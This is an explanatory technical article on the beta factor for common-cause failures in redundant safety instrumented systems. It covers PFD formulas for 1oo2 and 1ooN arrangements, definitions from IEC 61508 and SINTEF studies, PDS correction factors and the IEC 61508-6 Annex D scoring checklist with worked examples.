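# The beta factor and the quantification of common-cause failure

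## Why redundant safety systems fail together

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more redundant components, at once or within a short time, from one shared cause. Engineers duplicate sensors, valves and pumps in chemical plants, on oil platforms and in nuclear power stations so that a safety system still works when one of them fails, but a common-cause failure disables the original and the spare together. Reliability estimates for such systems have to allow for this. The simplest way is to use a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a component's failures that also fail its redundant partners through a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling these failures to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 and say that practically every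 functional safety standard now requires analysts to take them into account.

### Two sensors on one vessel

A vessel can burst if the pressure inside gets too high. To prevent this, a sensor can measure the pressure, a logic unit can compare the reading with a limit, and a valve can shut off the inflow when the reading passes that limit. Bringing the vessel to a safe state to protect against this specific hazard is a safety function, a term from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC also publishes a companion standard, IEC 61511, for the process industries.

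Suppose the designers fit a second pressure sensor and wire the pair so that either one alone can trigger the shutdown. Each sensor is now a channel, which IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the first edition of IEC 61508's vocabulary, defines as an element or group of elements that independently performs a function. Two sensors on one vessel may not perform it independently, however. In its process-industry standard, IEC (2003) writes such arrangements as MooN, meaning that M of the N channels are enough to perform the function. The two sensors here are 1oo2, or one out of two. A 2oo3 arrangement needs signals from any two of the three sensors to trigger the shutdown, so one sensor stuck at a false high reading cannot stop the plant by itself.

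Some sensor failures, called random hardware failures, come from wear. Parts corrode and crack at different speeds, so a large stock of sensors fails at a fairly predictable rate, although nobody can tell when a particular one will fail. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a fault in specification, design, installation, maintenance or software, and a repair that doesn't change the design or procedure will usually leave the cause in place. According to ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability modelling (quoted in the drilling industry's glossary, the IADC Lexicon, under *Random Failure*), systematic failures occur with a probability of 1 when certain conditions hold. IEC holds that engineers can quantify random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not systematic ones.

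The effect of a failure is separate from its origin. A sensor that sticks at a high reading shuts the plant down needlessly, which costs money but hurts nobody, while one that sticks at a low reading has failed dangerously. A self-test may catch the fault and raise an alarm, so that the crew can repair the sensor, usually within days. Otherwise this is a dangerous undetected failure, meaning that the channel can no longer perform the safety function and the fault stays hidden until a test or a real demand reveals it. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF of some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, gives the example of a valve that does not close during a functional test. The study concentrates on dangerous undetected failures because they typically contribute most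 to the time a safety system is unavailable.

Hidden failures are also why reliability is usually measured as an average. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that a safety function does not work when needed. Suppose a sensor has one dangerous undetected failure in 500 years of service and is tested once a year. The failure can happen at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half a year. The sensor's PFD is therefore half a year divided by 500 years, or 1 in 1,000. In symbols, this is λτ/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ is the interval between tests.

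The IEC sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The bands below apply to low-demand functions, which are called on no more than once a year. The figures come from a reference poster by PR electronics, an instrument maker. The last column adapts the plain wording that Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer, uses for the lower levels and extends it to all four.

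| Level | Average PFD | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 10⁻² up to 10⁻¹ | at most 1 dangerous failure in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | from 10⁻³ up to 10⁻² | at most 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁴ up to 10⁻³ | at most 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | from 10⁻⁵ up to 10⁻⁴ | at most 1 in 10,000 |

The bands apply to the whole function, from sensor to valve, so the sensors may use only part of the allowance. A SIL also includes requirements for how people specify, design and maintain the system, because a PFD calculated from hardware failure rates leaves out many systematic failures.

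### The product rule and the technician

If two of these sensors, installed side by side, each fail on one demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of demands, or one in a million. The true average is slightly worse. Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for a 1oo2 pair gives about 1.3 in a million for independent failures, because technicians test both sensors at the same time, so both are most likely to be in a failed state late in the same interval. The second sensor costs about as much as the first and appears to cut the failure probability by a factor of a thousand, which would be hard to match by improving a single sensor at a similar cost.

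The 1997 IEC text sets a lower limit of 10⁻⁵ on the PFD that an assessor can claim for a single safety-related system in low-demand service, and notes that a single system may well contain more than one channel. One in a million is ten times below that limit, so IEC does not allow anyone to claim it.

The product rule holds only if the failure of one sensor carries no information about the other. In general, the probability that sensors A and B have both failed is

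P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B),

where P(A | B) is the probability that A has failed given that B has. Independence means that P(A | B) is the same as P(A), here one in 1,000. But suppose that one technician calibrates both sensors on the same morning, against a reference gauge that is itself wrong, and sets both to trip far above the true limit. The two readings agree, no alarm sounds, and neither sensor will trip in time. If one in ten of the occasions on which B is dead is an occasion of this sort, P(A | B) is roughly one in ten, and the pair fails on about one demand in 10,000. The pair is still ten times better than a single sensor. It is also a hundred times worse than the product rule promised, and a third sensor would hardly help if the same technician set it on the same round.

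Those figures are illustrative, but the case is a standard one. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, draws it as a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an unwanted outcome. Both sensors miss the high pressure if each fails at random. A single event can also make both miss it, if somebody miscalibrates the pair or if solids plug the common tap, the connection through which both sensors measure the pressure in the vessel.

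Dependence can also make a failure less likely. When two machines heat or shake each other, for example, stopping one for repair reduces the stress on the other. Rausand mentions this for completeness, but reliability analysts mostly worry about dependence that makes joint failure more likely than the product rule implies.

### Root causes and coupling factors

Rausand splits the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed and not just one. In the calibration example, the root cause is the faulty gauge, and the coupling factor is that the same person used it on both sensors, following the same procedure. Hauge and colleagues give a similar case involving all the transmitters on one vessel. In another of their cases, a well begins to produce more sand (the root cause), which wears down two similar valves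 in the same stretch of pipe (the coupling factor). They point out that a coupling factor triggers nothing by itself. Two identical valves can sit in one pipe for decades without harm if no root cause arises.

Coupling factors are things that redundant components have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen list design, hardware, software, function, installation staff, maintenance staff, procedures, interfaces, environment and location. Two sensors that an operator buys together and mounts on one vessel will share nearly all of these.

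Distinguishing the root cause from the coupling is useful because engineers can defend against either. A sand filter or better training for technicians removes a root cause, which reduces single failures as well as joint ones. Separation, which means keeping channels physically or electrically apart, weakens the coupling. For example, the operator can move one of two transmitters to a different stretch of pipe. Diversity, which means performing the same function by different means, also weakens the coupling, as when two level gauges work on different physical principles. Operators can't control some root causes, such as snow, sea spray or acid in the process fluid, so for these they can only work on the coupling. Hauge and colleagues warn that diversity can also lead to mistakes, because with more kinds of device in a plant, technicians handle each kind less often and are less familiar with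 it.

In practice the root cause often stays unknown. The same researchers found that crews commonly replaced a failed detector with another of the same type without investigating further. When a valve stuck during a test, somebody would clean and lubricate it, see it move, and close the job. Such records can show that several similar components failed in the same way without showing why.

Joint failures need not happen at the same moment. Rausand gives the example of rising humidity in a room of gas detectors. Every detector becomes more likely to fail, but they fail one after another, possibly with long gaps between them. When failures are hidden, this can be as bad as a simultaneous loss. If one of two detectors fails in March and the other in June, and the next test is in December, the plant has no working detector for half the year. Analysts therefore have to choose how far apart failures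 can be and still count as joint. Hauge and colleagues counted only failures that were discovered in the same test, or at the same time in operation.

### Cascades and shared equipment

Cascading failure is one of two kinds of event that look much like common-cause failure. The first component to fail shifts its load onto its neighbours, which then fail too. If one of two pumps stops and the other burns out from carrying the full flow, the first failure caused the second. The two miscalibrated sensors, by contrast, would each have been useless even if the other had worked. Hauge and colleagues deliberately left cascades out of their study, partly because they are seldom identifiable from maintenance notifications, but they concede that a few may have been included.

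The second kind is the failure of a piece of equipment that several channels share. Hauge and colleagues describe an installation where several emergency shutdown valves needed hydraulic power to close. During a shutdown, some of them closed more slowly than required. Because the shutdown happened during a fire, it prompted a closer investigation than a routine test might have. The valves all drew power from one hydraulic unit, which a crew had recently overhauled and flushed, and air had probably remained in the hydraulic lines. The slow closures had first looked like a typical common-cause failure, but Hauge and colleagues conclude that the unit was a common component and that an analyst should ideally model it as a separate source of failure.

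A hydraulic unit has its own failure rate and can appear in the reliability model as a single item on which all the valves depend. An analyst who models it this way and also counts the resulting slow valves as common-cause valve failures counts the same event twice. Rausand and Lundteigen call the first treatment explicit modelling and recommend it for specific causes that have data, such as a loss of power or shared equipment. An implicit model such as the beta factor covers the remaining shared causes.

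The line between the two is less firm than this suggests. If the botched overhaul is described as the root cause and the hydraulic unit as the coupling factor, the same incident fits the definition of a common-cause failure quite well. Rausand's own fault tree includes the plugged tap, which is plainly shared equipment, under common-cause failure. What counts as the remainder depends on how much the analyst has already modelled separately.

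### Definitions that disagree

Rausand and Lundteigen observe that after almost five decades of analysis there is still no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 defines it as a failure in which one or more events cause concurrent failures of two or more separate channels, "leading to system failure". The IEC's 2003 standard for the process industry uses nearly the same wording but omits "concurrent", so it sets no condition on timing. NASA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency do not require the whole system to fail. NASA requires the failures to occur within one mission, while the Nuclear Energy Agency requires two or more components to be in a failed state simultaneously or within a short interval as a direct result of a shared cause.

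Definitions of common-cause failure disagree mainly on whether the failures must disable the system. In 1980 Smith and Watson reviewed nine definitions and drew from them six attributes that a proper one should have, the sixth being that the failures seriously disable the system. Hauge and colleagues keep the first five and drop the sixth. Their example is a 2oo4 arrangement, which needs only two of its four channels, so it still functions after one cause disables the other two. IEC's wording does not count this event as a common-cause failure. It would be odd to discard it because the designers had installed enough spares, since it plainly is a common-cause failure for anyone who wants to learn how often one cause disables several components.

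They also count joint failures of components that are not redundant partners, such as two blowdown valves (valves that release gas to relieve a plant in an emergency) that serve different sections of the plant. They argue that the operator may need both in a fire. The choice is defensible, but it increases the count by including failures that don't belong in the β of a redundant pair.

The term "common mode failure" adds to the confusion because sources define it differently. Hauge and colleagues use it for common-cause failures in which all the components fail in the same way. Under ISO/TR 12489, as quoted in the IADC Lexicon, common mode failures may have different causes, so some of them would not be common-cause failures.

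IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft third edition of the vocabulary, went out for a vote in February 2025. It is due to replace the 2010 text and may change the wording. The differences remain in the existing data, so an engineer who uses a β from one industry's records in another industry's calculation needs to know which events its compilers counted.

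## What the beta factor says and what it assumes

Karl Fleming devised the beta factor in the mid-1970s at General Atomic, a San Diego company working on a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974) still used the term "common mode". *Common-Cause Failure Considerations in Predicting HTGR Cooling System Reliability* (Fleming and Hannaman, 1976) estimated how likely the reactor's cooling systems were to fail. Nuclear analysts have since moved mostly to models with more parameters, such as the alpha factor, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The beta factor has lasted better outside the nuclear industry, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) still calls it the default model in standards such as IEC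 61508.

### One failure rate in two parts

Let λ be the rate at which one channel suffers dangerous undetected failures. Fleming's model splits λ into an independent part and a common part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

A pressure sensor with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour fails about once in 114 years. If β is 5%, the sensor fails by itself at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and shared events disable it and its partner together at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about once in 2,300 years. Rausand notes that β is also the conditional probability that a failure had a common cause, given that a sensor has failed.

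β is a fraction of one component's failures, not of the events a plant logs. Each of the two sensors has its own independent failures, but a common event disables both and is logged once. Of every 195 events in this pair, 190 disable one sensor and five disable both, so common events make up 2.6% of the log even though β is 5%.

### The formula for a pair

Suppose that technicians test both sensors at the same time, find them working, and come back after an interval τ. At time t after the test, each sensor has failed by itself with a probability of about (1 − β)λt, as long as that number is small. The probability that both have done so is the square, ((1 − β)λt)². Averaged over the interval from 0 to τ, t² comes to τ²/3, so the independent failures contribute ((1 − β)λτ)²/3. A common event has happened by time t with a probability of about βλt, which averages βλτ/2. Adding the two contributions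 gives the probability of failure on demand for a 1oo2 pair:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

The independent term has a 3 in the denominator, although squaring a single sensor's average PFD of λτ/2 would give a 4. *Reliability*, a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, attributes the difference to testing both channels together. This is why the product rule was slightly too optimistic even for independent sensors, because the average of a square is larger than the square of an average.

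IEC 61508 reaches the same result by counting downtime. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, explain that the first hidden failure in a group lasts τ/2 on average before the next test, and the second lasts τ/3. For the pair, the standard multiplies 2((1 − β)λ)² by τ/2 and by τ/3, which again gives ((1 − β)λτ)²/3. The full IEC formula also includes repair times and a separate fraction, β_D, for common failures that a self-test reveals. Those failures usually matter little, because crews can repair the sensors soon after the alarm.

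### What a few percent does to the result

The table applies the formula to the sensor above with one test a year, so τ = 8,760 hours and λτ = 0.00876.

| β | Independent term | Common term | PFD of the pair | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
| 2% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| 5% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |

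If the sensors share no failures, their PFD lies well inside the SIL 4 band. It moves into SIL 3 once β exceeds about 1.7%. The common-cause term overtakes the independent one at a much lower β, roughly 0.6%. At a β of 5%, the common-cause term makes up nine-tenths of the total, so what the analyst knows about independent failures hardly affects the result.

A single sensor has a PFD of 4.4 × 10⁻³. Adding the second sensor lowers this by a factor of about 170 if the two share no failures, 39 if β is 2%, and less than 10 if β is 10%. In this model, redundancy can never improve on a single channel by more than a factor of 1/β, however good the sensors are.

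### Why a third sensor barely helps

For a 1ooN arrangement, where any one of N channels is enough, SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* gives the contribution of independent failures as (λτ)ᴺ/(N + 1). Splitting off the common part as before gives

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)ᴺ/(N + 1) + βλτ/2.

Only the independent term contains N. With β at zero, a third sensor would lower the PFD from 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, and a fourth would lower it to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. With β at 5%, a third sensor lowers the PFD from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, and more sensors bring no further reduction because βλτ/2 alone is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. A third sensor can still matter near a SIL boundary. With β at 2%, it lowers the PFD from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, just back inside SIL 4, while a fourth makes no measurable difference.

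An engineer who needs a lower figure has to reduce β, λ or τ. Testing twice as often halves the floor. Staggering the tests can do the same without testing either sensor more often. If a crew tests one sensor every January and the other every July, and checks the other sensor whenever it finds a fault, a failure common to both stays hidden for at most six months. The 61508 Association therefore divides the common-cause term by the number of channels when tests are staggered, provided that a failure in any channel leads to a test of all the others.

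### Two quantities that β resembles

β is a share of a failure rate, though people sometimes read it as a correlation coefficient, and the two can be close when failures are rare. For the pair with β at 5%, the correlation between "sensor A is dead" and "sensor B is dead" on a random demand is 5.1%. This correlation depends on how long the sensors have been running. After 114 years without a test, it would be about 3%, with β unchanged. The correlation between the sensors' lifetimes is β/(2 − β), or 2.6%. β also cannot be negative, as a correlation can.

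β applies only once a sensor has failed, so a β of 5% does not mean that the pair fails on 5% of demands. The pair fails on about one demand in 4,100. If one sensor has failed on a demand, the probability that the other has failed too is 5.5%, which is β plus a small addition for independent failures that happen to coincide.

For some arrangements, a higher β even lowers the calculated PFD. A customer of exida, a functional safety consultancy, asked why this happened with four valves in a 4oo4 arrangement, where all four had to work. This arrangement has no redundancy for a common cause to defeat. Four valves that fail separately can cause four failures of the function, while four that fail together cause only one. In Fleming's model the PFD is then (4 − 3β)λτ/2, which falls steadily as β rises. The slides of The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) show that the IEC formula for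 a 2oo2 pair, which also has no redundancy, leaves β out.

### Constant rates and complete tests

The formula treats λ as constant throughout the equipment's useful life. The 61508 Association calls this a "useful approximation" and adds that failure rates for similar components often vary by up to a factor of three above or below the norm, depending on where they are installed. For the pair at a β of 5%, the PFD ranges from 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ across those values of λ. This variation in λ alone changes the PFD more than raising β from 2% to 10% does.

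Ageing has only a small effect on the PFD. Suppose both sensors fail at half the average rate in the first half of their lives and at one and a half times the average in the second half. Independent double failures then become 25% more common, because they depend on the square of the rate. The average common-cause term stays the same as long as β does, so with β at 5% the PFD rises by only 2 or 3%. The PFD would rise more in a plant that keeps its sensors well past their useful life.

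The formula also assumes, more doubtfully, that each test finds every hidden failure. The 61508 Association works through a pressure protection function with three transmitters, a logic unit and two valves. Its PFD is 1.4 × 10⁻³ if the tests are complete. If they miss 15% of the valves' hidden failures, 10% of the transmitters' and 2% of the logic unit's, the PFD is 3.4 × 10⁻³. A missed failure remains until somebody replaces or fully refurbishes the equipment, and it can be common to both channels. The technician with the faulty reference gauge, for example, will miss the error at every annual test because both sensors agree with the gauge.

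### Identical components

Common-cause models usually assume that the channels are interchangeable. As Rausand states this assumption, every channel has the same constant failure rate, any two channels are as likely to fail together as any other two, and removing a channel does not affect how the rest fail.

Diversity deliberately breaks the first condition. Suppose an operator pairs the sensor above with one of another make that fails four times as often. A β of 5% then implies shared events at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if the analyst starts from the better sensor, and at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour if they start from the worse one. But a shared event disables both sensors, so it can have only one rate. *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis* (Nero, 2025) gives each channel its own β and combines them into an effective value for the group. In a set of case studies, this reduced the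 effective value by 4% to 28%. The method makes the calculation tidier, but the analyst still has to supply a β for each channel.

### Common failures in proportion to all failures

Because β multiplies λ, the common rate changes whenever the total does. Rausand criticises one consequence, which is that the model can count prevented common failures as independent ones. If an operator puts up a weather hood that removes half of the common failures, the analyst will usually halve β and leave λ alone, which raises the independent rate, (1 − β)λ. Rausand remarks that analysts could compensate for this but often forget to. The alternative C-factor model defines the common rate as a fraction C of the independent rate, so fewer common failures mean fewer failures overall. For the pair in the table, the difference is tiny and errs on the cautious side.

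The opposite case is more troubling. Suppose the operator replaces both sensors with a make that fails half as often, and keeps β at 5%. The calculated common term also halves, from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. But if the shared failures came from a tap plugged with solids or from a technician's bad gauge, the new sensors will have just as many of them. The common rate is still 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the true β is now 10%, and the calculation shows an improvement that the plant did not get. Analysts should therefore often use a higher β for better components.

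### Causes that spare some of the channels

In Fleming's model, a shared cause disables every channel in the group. For two channels this is true by definition, since a cause that affects only one of them is not shared. With four channels, the model allows a single event to disable one channel or all four, but not two or three.

Field records contain such events all the same. In their study of Norwegian maintenance notifications, Hauge and colleagues examined 346 level transmitters with 54 dangerous undetected failures. Of these, 41 were single failures, and the other 13 came from three common events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. The researchers describe estimates of β from such data as "illogical", because the model rules out some of what they observed, and they compare three ways of making one:

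- Dividing all 13 common failures by the 54 gives a β of 24%. They consider this rather conservative, because the transmitters in an event need not belong to the same safety function.
- Counting each event as if it had disabled only two transmitters gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. This errs in the other direction, since it ignores seven of the nine failures in the largest event.
- An estimator that asks how likely one particular neighbour is to fail as well gives 18%, if the transmitters sit in groups of nine.

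The group size of nine is an assumption based on the largest event, because the records did not show how the transmitters were connected. With groups of 20, the same formula would give 7%. The records contain only three common-cause events, so the result depends as much on the counting rule as on the data.

### Correction factors for larger groups

The last of those estimators belongs to PDS, a Norwegian method for calculating the reliability of safety systems. Its handbook, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), offers the method's treatment of common-cause failure as a remedy for weaknesses in the IEC standards. In PDS, if one component has failed, β is always the probability that a particular other one fails from the same cause. A configuration factor, C_MooN, adjusts this for the voting arrangement, so the common term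 becomes C_MooN × βλτ/2.

A group of three sensors shows why the factor has to depend on the voting. Let h be the fraction of events disabling sensors A and B that also disable C. Events that disable all three occur at a rate of hβλ. Events that disable only A and B occur at a rate of (1 − h)βλ, as do those for each of the other two pairs. A 1oo3 arrangement fails only if all three sensors are lost, so its factor is h. A 2oo3 arrangement fails if at least two are lost, so its factor is 3(1 − h) + h, or 3 − 2h.

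Fleming's model is the case h = 1, in which both factors equal 1. If half of the shared causes spare the third sensor, the factor is 0.5 for 1oo3, where any one sensor is enough, and 2 for 2oo3, where two must agree. The plain beta factor then overstates the failure probability of 1oo3 and understates that of 2oo3. A third channel in a 1oo3 arrangement therefore lowers the floor of βλτ/2 if some shared causes spare that channel, but the reduction can't be calculated without knowing h.

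SINTEF reported that the committee revising IEC 61508 had proposed similar correction factors, and the 2010 edition includes a table of them. For a 2oo3 arrangement the multiplier is 1.5. In The 61508 Association's worked example, this raises the β of the three pressure transmitters from 10% to 15% and their PFD from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The PFD of the whole function rises proportionally much less, from 1.29 × 10⁻³ to 1.40 × 10⁻³, because the two valves account for most of it and, as a 1oo2 pair, need no correction.

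### The same pairs, different groups

Lagos and Ávila show how much the choice of h matters by setting several failure models to the same pairwise β. They define pairwise β as the share of one component's failure rate that comes from events that also disable a given other component, which matches the PDS definition. All the models then give the same results for any pair. Two of the models are long established. In the lethal-shock model, a shared event disables every component, as Fleming assumed. In the binomial failure rate model, which *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* credits to W. E. Vesely, a shock strikes the whole group and each component fails independently with the same probability.

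Three components all fail together at a rate of βλ under lethal shocks, and at a rate of β²λ in the binomial version that Lagos and Ávila use, where every failure comes from a shock. For the sensors in the table at a β of 5%, simultaneous triple failures contribute 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to the PFD of a 1oo3 arrangement in the lethal-shock model and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ in the binomial one, a factor of 20. The order reverses for a 2oo3 arrangement, because shocks that disable at least two sensors are 2.9 times as frequent in the binomial model. Neither model is therefore the safe choice for every kind of voting.

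The gap widens as groups grow. For 30 components, Lagos and Ávila calculated the average number that fail in the first event that disables any. Across their six models with shared shocks, this average ranges from 1.05 to 1.91 at a β of 5%, from 1.24 to 6.0 at 20%, and from 1.94 to 15.0 at 50%. The lowest average at 5% comes from the lethal-shock model, in which nearly every event disables one component and a rare one disables all 30. These are calculations, not field data, and few safety functions have 30 redundant channels.

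## How IEC 61508 turns a checklist into a beta factor

An engineer who has picked two sensors and a test interval still needs a value for β, but a single plant rarely has enough joint failures on record to estimate one. Under Annex D of IEC 61508-6, the engineer instead answers questions about the design, maintenance and surroundings of the channels, adds up the points for the favourable answers, and looks up β in a table with four rows.

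Annex D of Part 6 is informative, meaning it gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a project can take β from another source and still comply. The current edition of Part 6 (IEC, 2010) dates from April 2010 and replaced one from 1998. In *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) count 37 questions in the Annex D checklist, grouped into eight categories.

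The points below come from IEC's 1997 draft of Part 6, which has 39 questions in the same eight categories as the 2010 edition. They show how the method works but are out of date, so calculating a β today requires the points from the 2010 edition. Two of the draft's questions awarded points for extra channels. The 2010 edition uses separate multipliers to adjust β for the number of channels, which probably explains why its list is shorter.

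### Two columns of points

The engineer scores the sensors, the logic and the actuators (the valves and their drives) separately because they work under different conditions. A logic unit usually sits in a controlled room, while sensors may be mounted outdoors on pipework. The checklist has one set of points for the logic and another for the sensors and actuators.

Each favourable answer earns points in column X, column Y or both. There are two columns because IEC considers that a large fraction of common-cause failures do not reach all the channels at once. Rising heat in a cabinet, for example, may stop one circuit board on Monday and its neighbour on Wednesday. If a self-test finds the first fault within a minute and the plant shuts down, the second failure does no harm. Anything that lengthens the gap between the failures gives the self-test more time to work. Using different technologies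 lengthens the gap because they are unlikely to fail at the same temperature, so it earns points in X. A design review earns points in Y because it removes a shared cause before the system exists, and self-tests do not make the review more effective.

The IEC compares the self-tests to an extra, partly diverse channel that runs alongside the others. Older relay-based safety systems usually allowed cross-checks only when the channels changed state, so a fault could go unnoticed in a relay that stayed on for months. Programmable electronics can compare channels continually.

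If the engineer counts only one of any mutually exclusive answers, the maximum score is 100 points, both for the logic and for sensors and actuators. Diversity and environmental testing are worth up to 20 points each, and the other six categories are worth up to 10 each.

### The diagnostic factor and the final table

The factor Z measures how good the self-tests are, based on the share of dangerous failures they find and how often they run.

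| Share of failures found | Logic, tests under 1 minute apart | Logic, 1 to 5 minutes | Sensors, under 2 hours | Sensors, 2 hours to 2 days | Sensors, 2 days to 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% or more | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 60% or more | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the tests run less often than this, Z is zero. It is also zero if nothing happens after a test finds a fault, because the plant has to reach a safe state before the failure can affect every channel. For sensors, IEC accepts any of three arrangements:

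- The system shuts the plant down automatically when it detects a fault.
- The system carries on with fewer channels and shuts the plant down when only one working channel is left.
- Staff follow a formal routine for investigating every fault within the claimed test interval, and either repair the channel or stop the plant.

If nobody deals with the first failed sensor in a 2oo3 group, a second one can fail in the same way, and the two will outvote the good one. The IEC doubts that process plants can shut down within the few minutes that the logic columns allow. A plant that takes longer gets no reduction in its beta factor for the self-tests of its logic.

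The engineer then calculates two scores:

S = X + Y, and S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y.

The same table converts both scores into beta factors. S gives β, which applies to the dangerous failures that self-tests miss, and S_D gives β_D, which applies to the ones the tests catch. When Z is 2, each point in column X counts three times towards S_D.

| Score | β or β_D for sensors and actuators | β or β_D for logic |
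|---|---|---|
| At least 120 | 1% | 0.5% |
| From 70 to 120 | 2% | 1% |
| From 45 to 70 | 5% | 2% |
| Below 45 | 10% | 5% |

S cannot exceed 100, so only S_D can reach the top row. For hidden failures, the 1997 draft therefore never gives a β below 1% for logic or 2% for sensors. A system with no favourable answers gets the same β as one with 44 points. A score of exactly 70 or 120 fits two rows.

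IEC notes that the highest values in the table are lower than people would normally use. Its reason is that the other requirements in IEC 61508 should already have reduced systematic failures, including those with a common cause. That reasoning doesn't apply to an operator who uses the table without following the rest of the standard.

### Scoring two pressure sensors

Suppose the two pressure sensors on a vessel are the same make and one technician maintains both. The table below gives the maximum score for sensors in each category of the 1997 draft, followed by the score this pair might get.

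| Category | Maximum | What the operator can show | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 10 | Separate routes for the signal cables | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Diversity and redundancy | 20 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Complexity, design, maturity and experience | 10 | Channels exchange only test and voting data; proven techniques; five years with the same hardware; over-voltage protection | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Assessment and feedback of data | 10 | Design reviews that considered common causes | 0 | 3.0 |
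| Procedures and human interface | 10 | A written system for tracing root causes; a rule against relocating redundant parts | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Competence, training and safety culture | 10 | Designers with training in common-cause failure | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Environmental control | 10 | Operation within the tested range; power cables apart from signal cables | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Environmental testing | 20 | Tests against all relevant influences | 10.0 | 10.0 |
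| Total | 100 | | 23.5 | 25.5 |

S is 49, so β is 5%. Suppose also that the system compares the two readings every hour, detects at least 90% of dangerous failures this way, and shuts the plant down when it detects one. Then Z is 1.5 and S_D is 23.5 × 2.5 + 25.5 = 84.25, so β_D is 2%.

The operator could replace one of the sensors with another manufacturer's model that works on a different physical principle. This earns 13 points, more than any other change to the sensors themselves, and raises S to 62, but β stays at 5%. Training the maintainers adds 5 points, and sending different technicians to the two sensors at different times adds 2.5, bringing S to 69.5, but β is still 5%. It falls to 2% only with a further measure, such as using separate test methods and people for each channel during commissioning. If nobody had carried out the environmental tests, the original pair would score 29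 and β would be 10%.

The checklist gives little weight to the two shared causes in Rausand's fault tree, the miscalibration and the plugged tap. It awards 2.5 points out of 100 for using different technicians at different times, which would guard against one person setting both sensors wrongly. No question covers sensors that share a tap. An engineer might still deal with the tap under a general question, which awards 3 points for using a failure analysis to find common causes and designing them out.

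IEC strongly recommends that each category earn at least a twentieth of the total score. For the original pair this minimum is 2.45 points, so its score of zero for diversity does not meet the recommendation. The formula has no penalty for this, so β remains 5%.

### IEC's own example

The 1997 draft works through four logic systems. Two are diverse, two are redundant but not diverse, and one of each kind has good self-tests.

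| | Diverse, good tests | Diverse, poor tests | Redundant, good tests | Redundant, poor tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 33.5 | 33.5 | 21 | 21 |
| Y | 25.5 | 25.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| S | 59 | 59 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| β as printed | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| β according to the final table | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| S_D | 126 | 59 | 86.5 | 44.5 |
| β_D | 0.5% | 2% | 1% | 5% |

Every system gets half of the maximum points in each category except diversity and diagnostics. These half scores are only illustrative, since a real answer gets all of its points or none. The diverse systems get 17.5 points for diversity, which is consistent with a pair that has one electronic and one relay channel, self-tests that use a different technology, and separate people for design, commissioning and maintenance. The redundant systems get 3 points for self-tests that use the same technology as the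 channels.

IEC prints a β of 2% for both redundant systems, but their score of 44.5 is below 45, so the final table gives 5%. In the last column, the same score yields 2% for β and 5% for β_D. This error hides the benefit of diversity. According to the table, diversity reduces β for hidden failures from 5% to 2%, but the printed values show no difference. An engineer who checks a calculation against this example should follow the table.

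The procedures category contains a smaller slip. IEC's "half the maximum" adds the points for low, medium and high test coverage, though a system can have only one of these. Without the slip, each S would be 1.5 points lower, but each system would stay in its current row.

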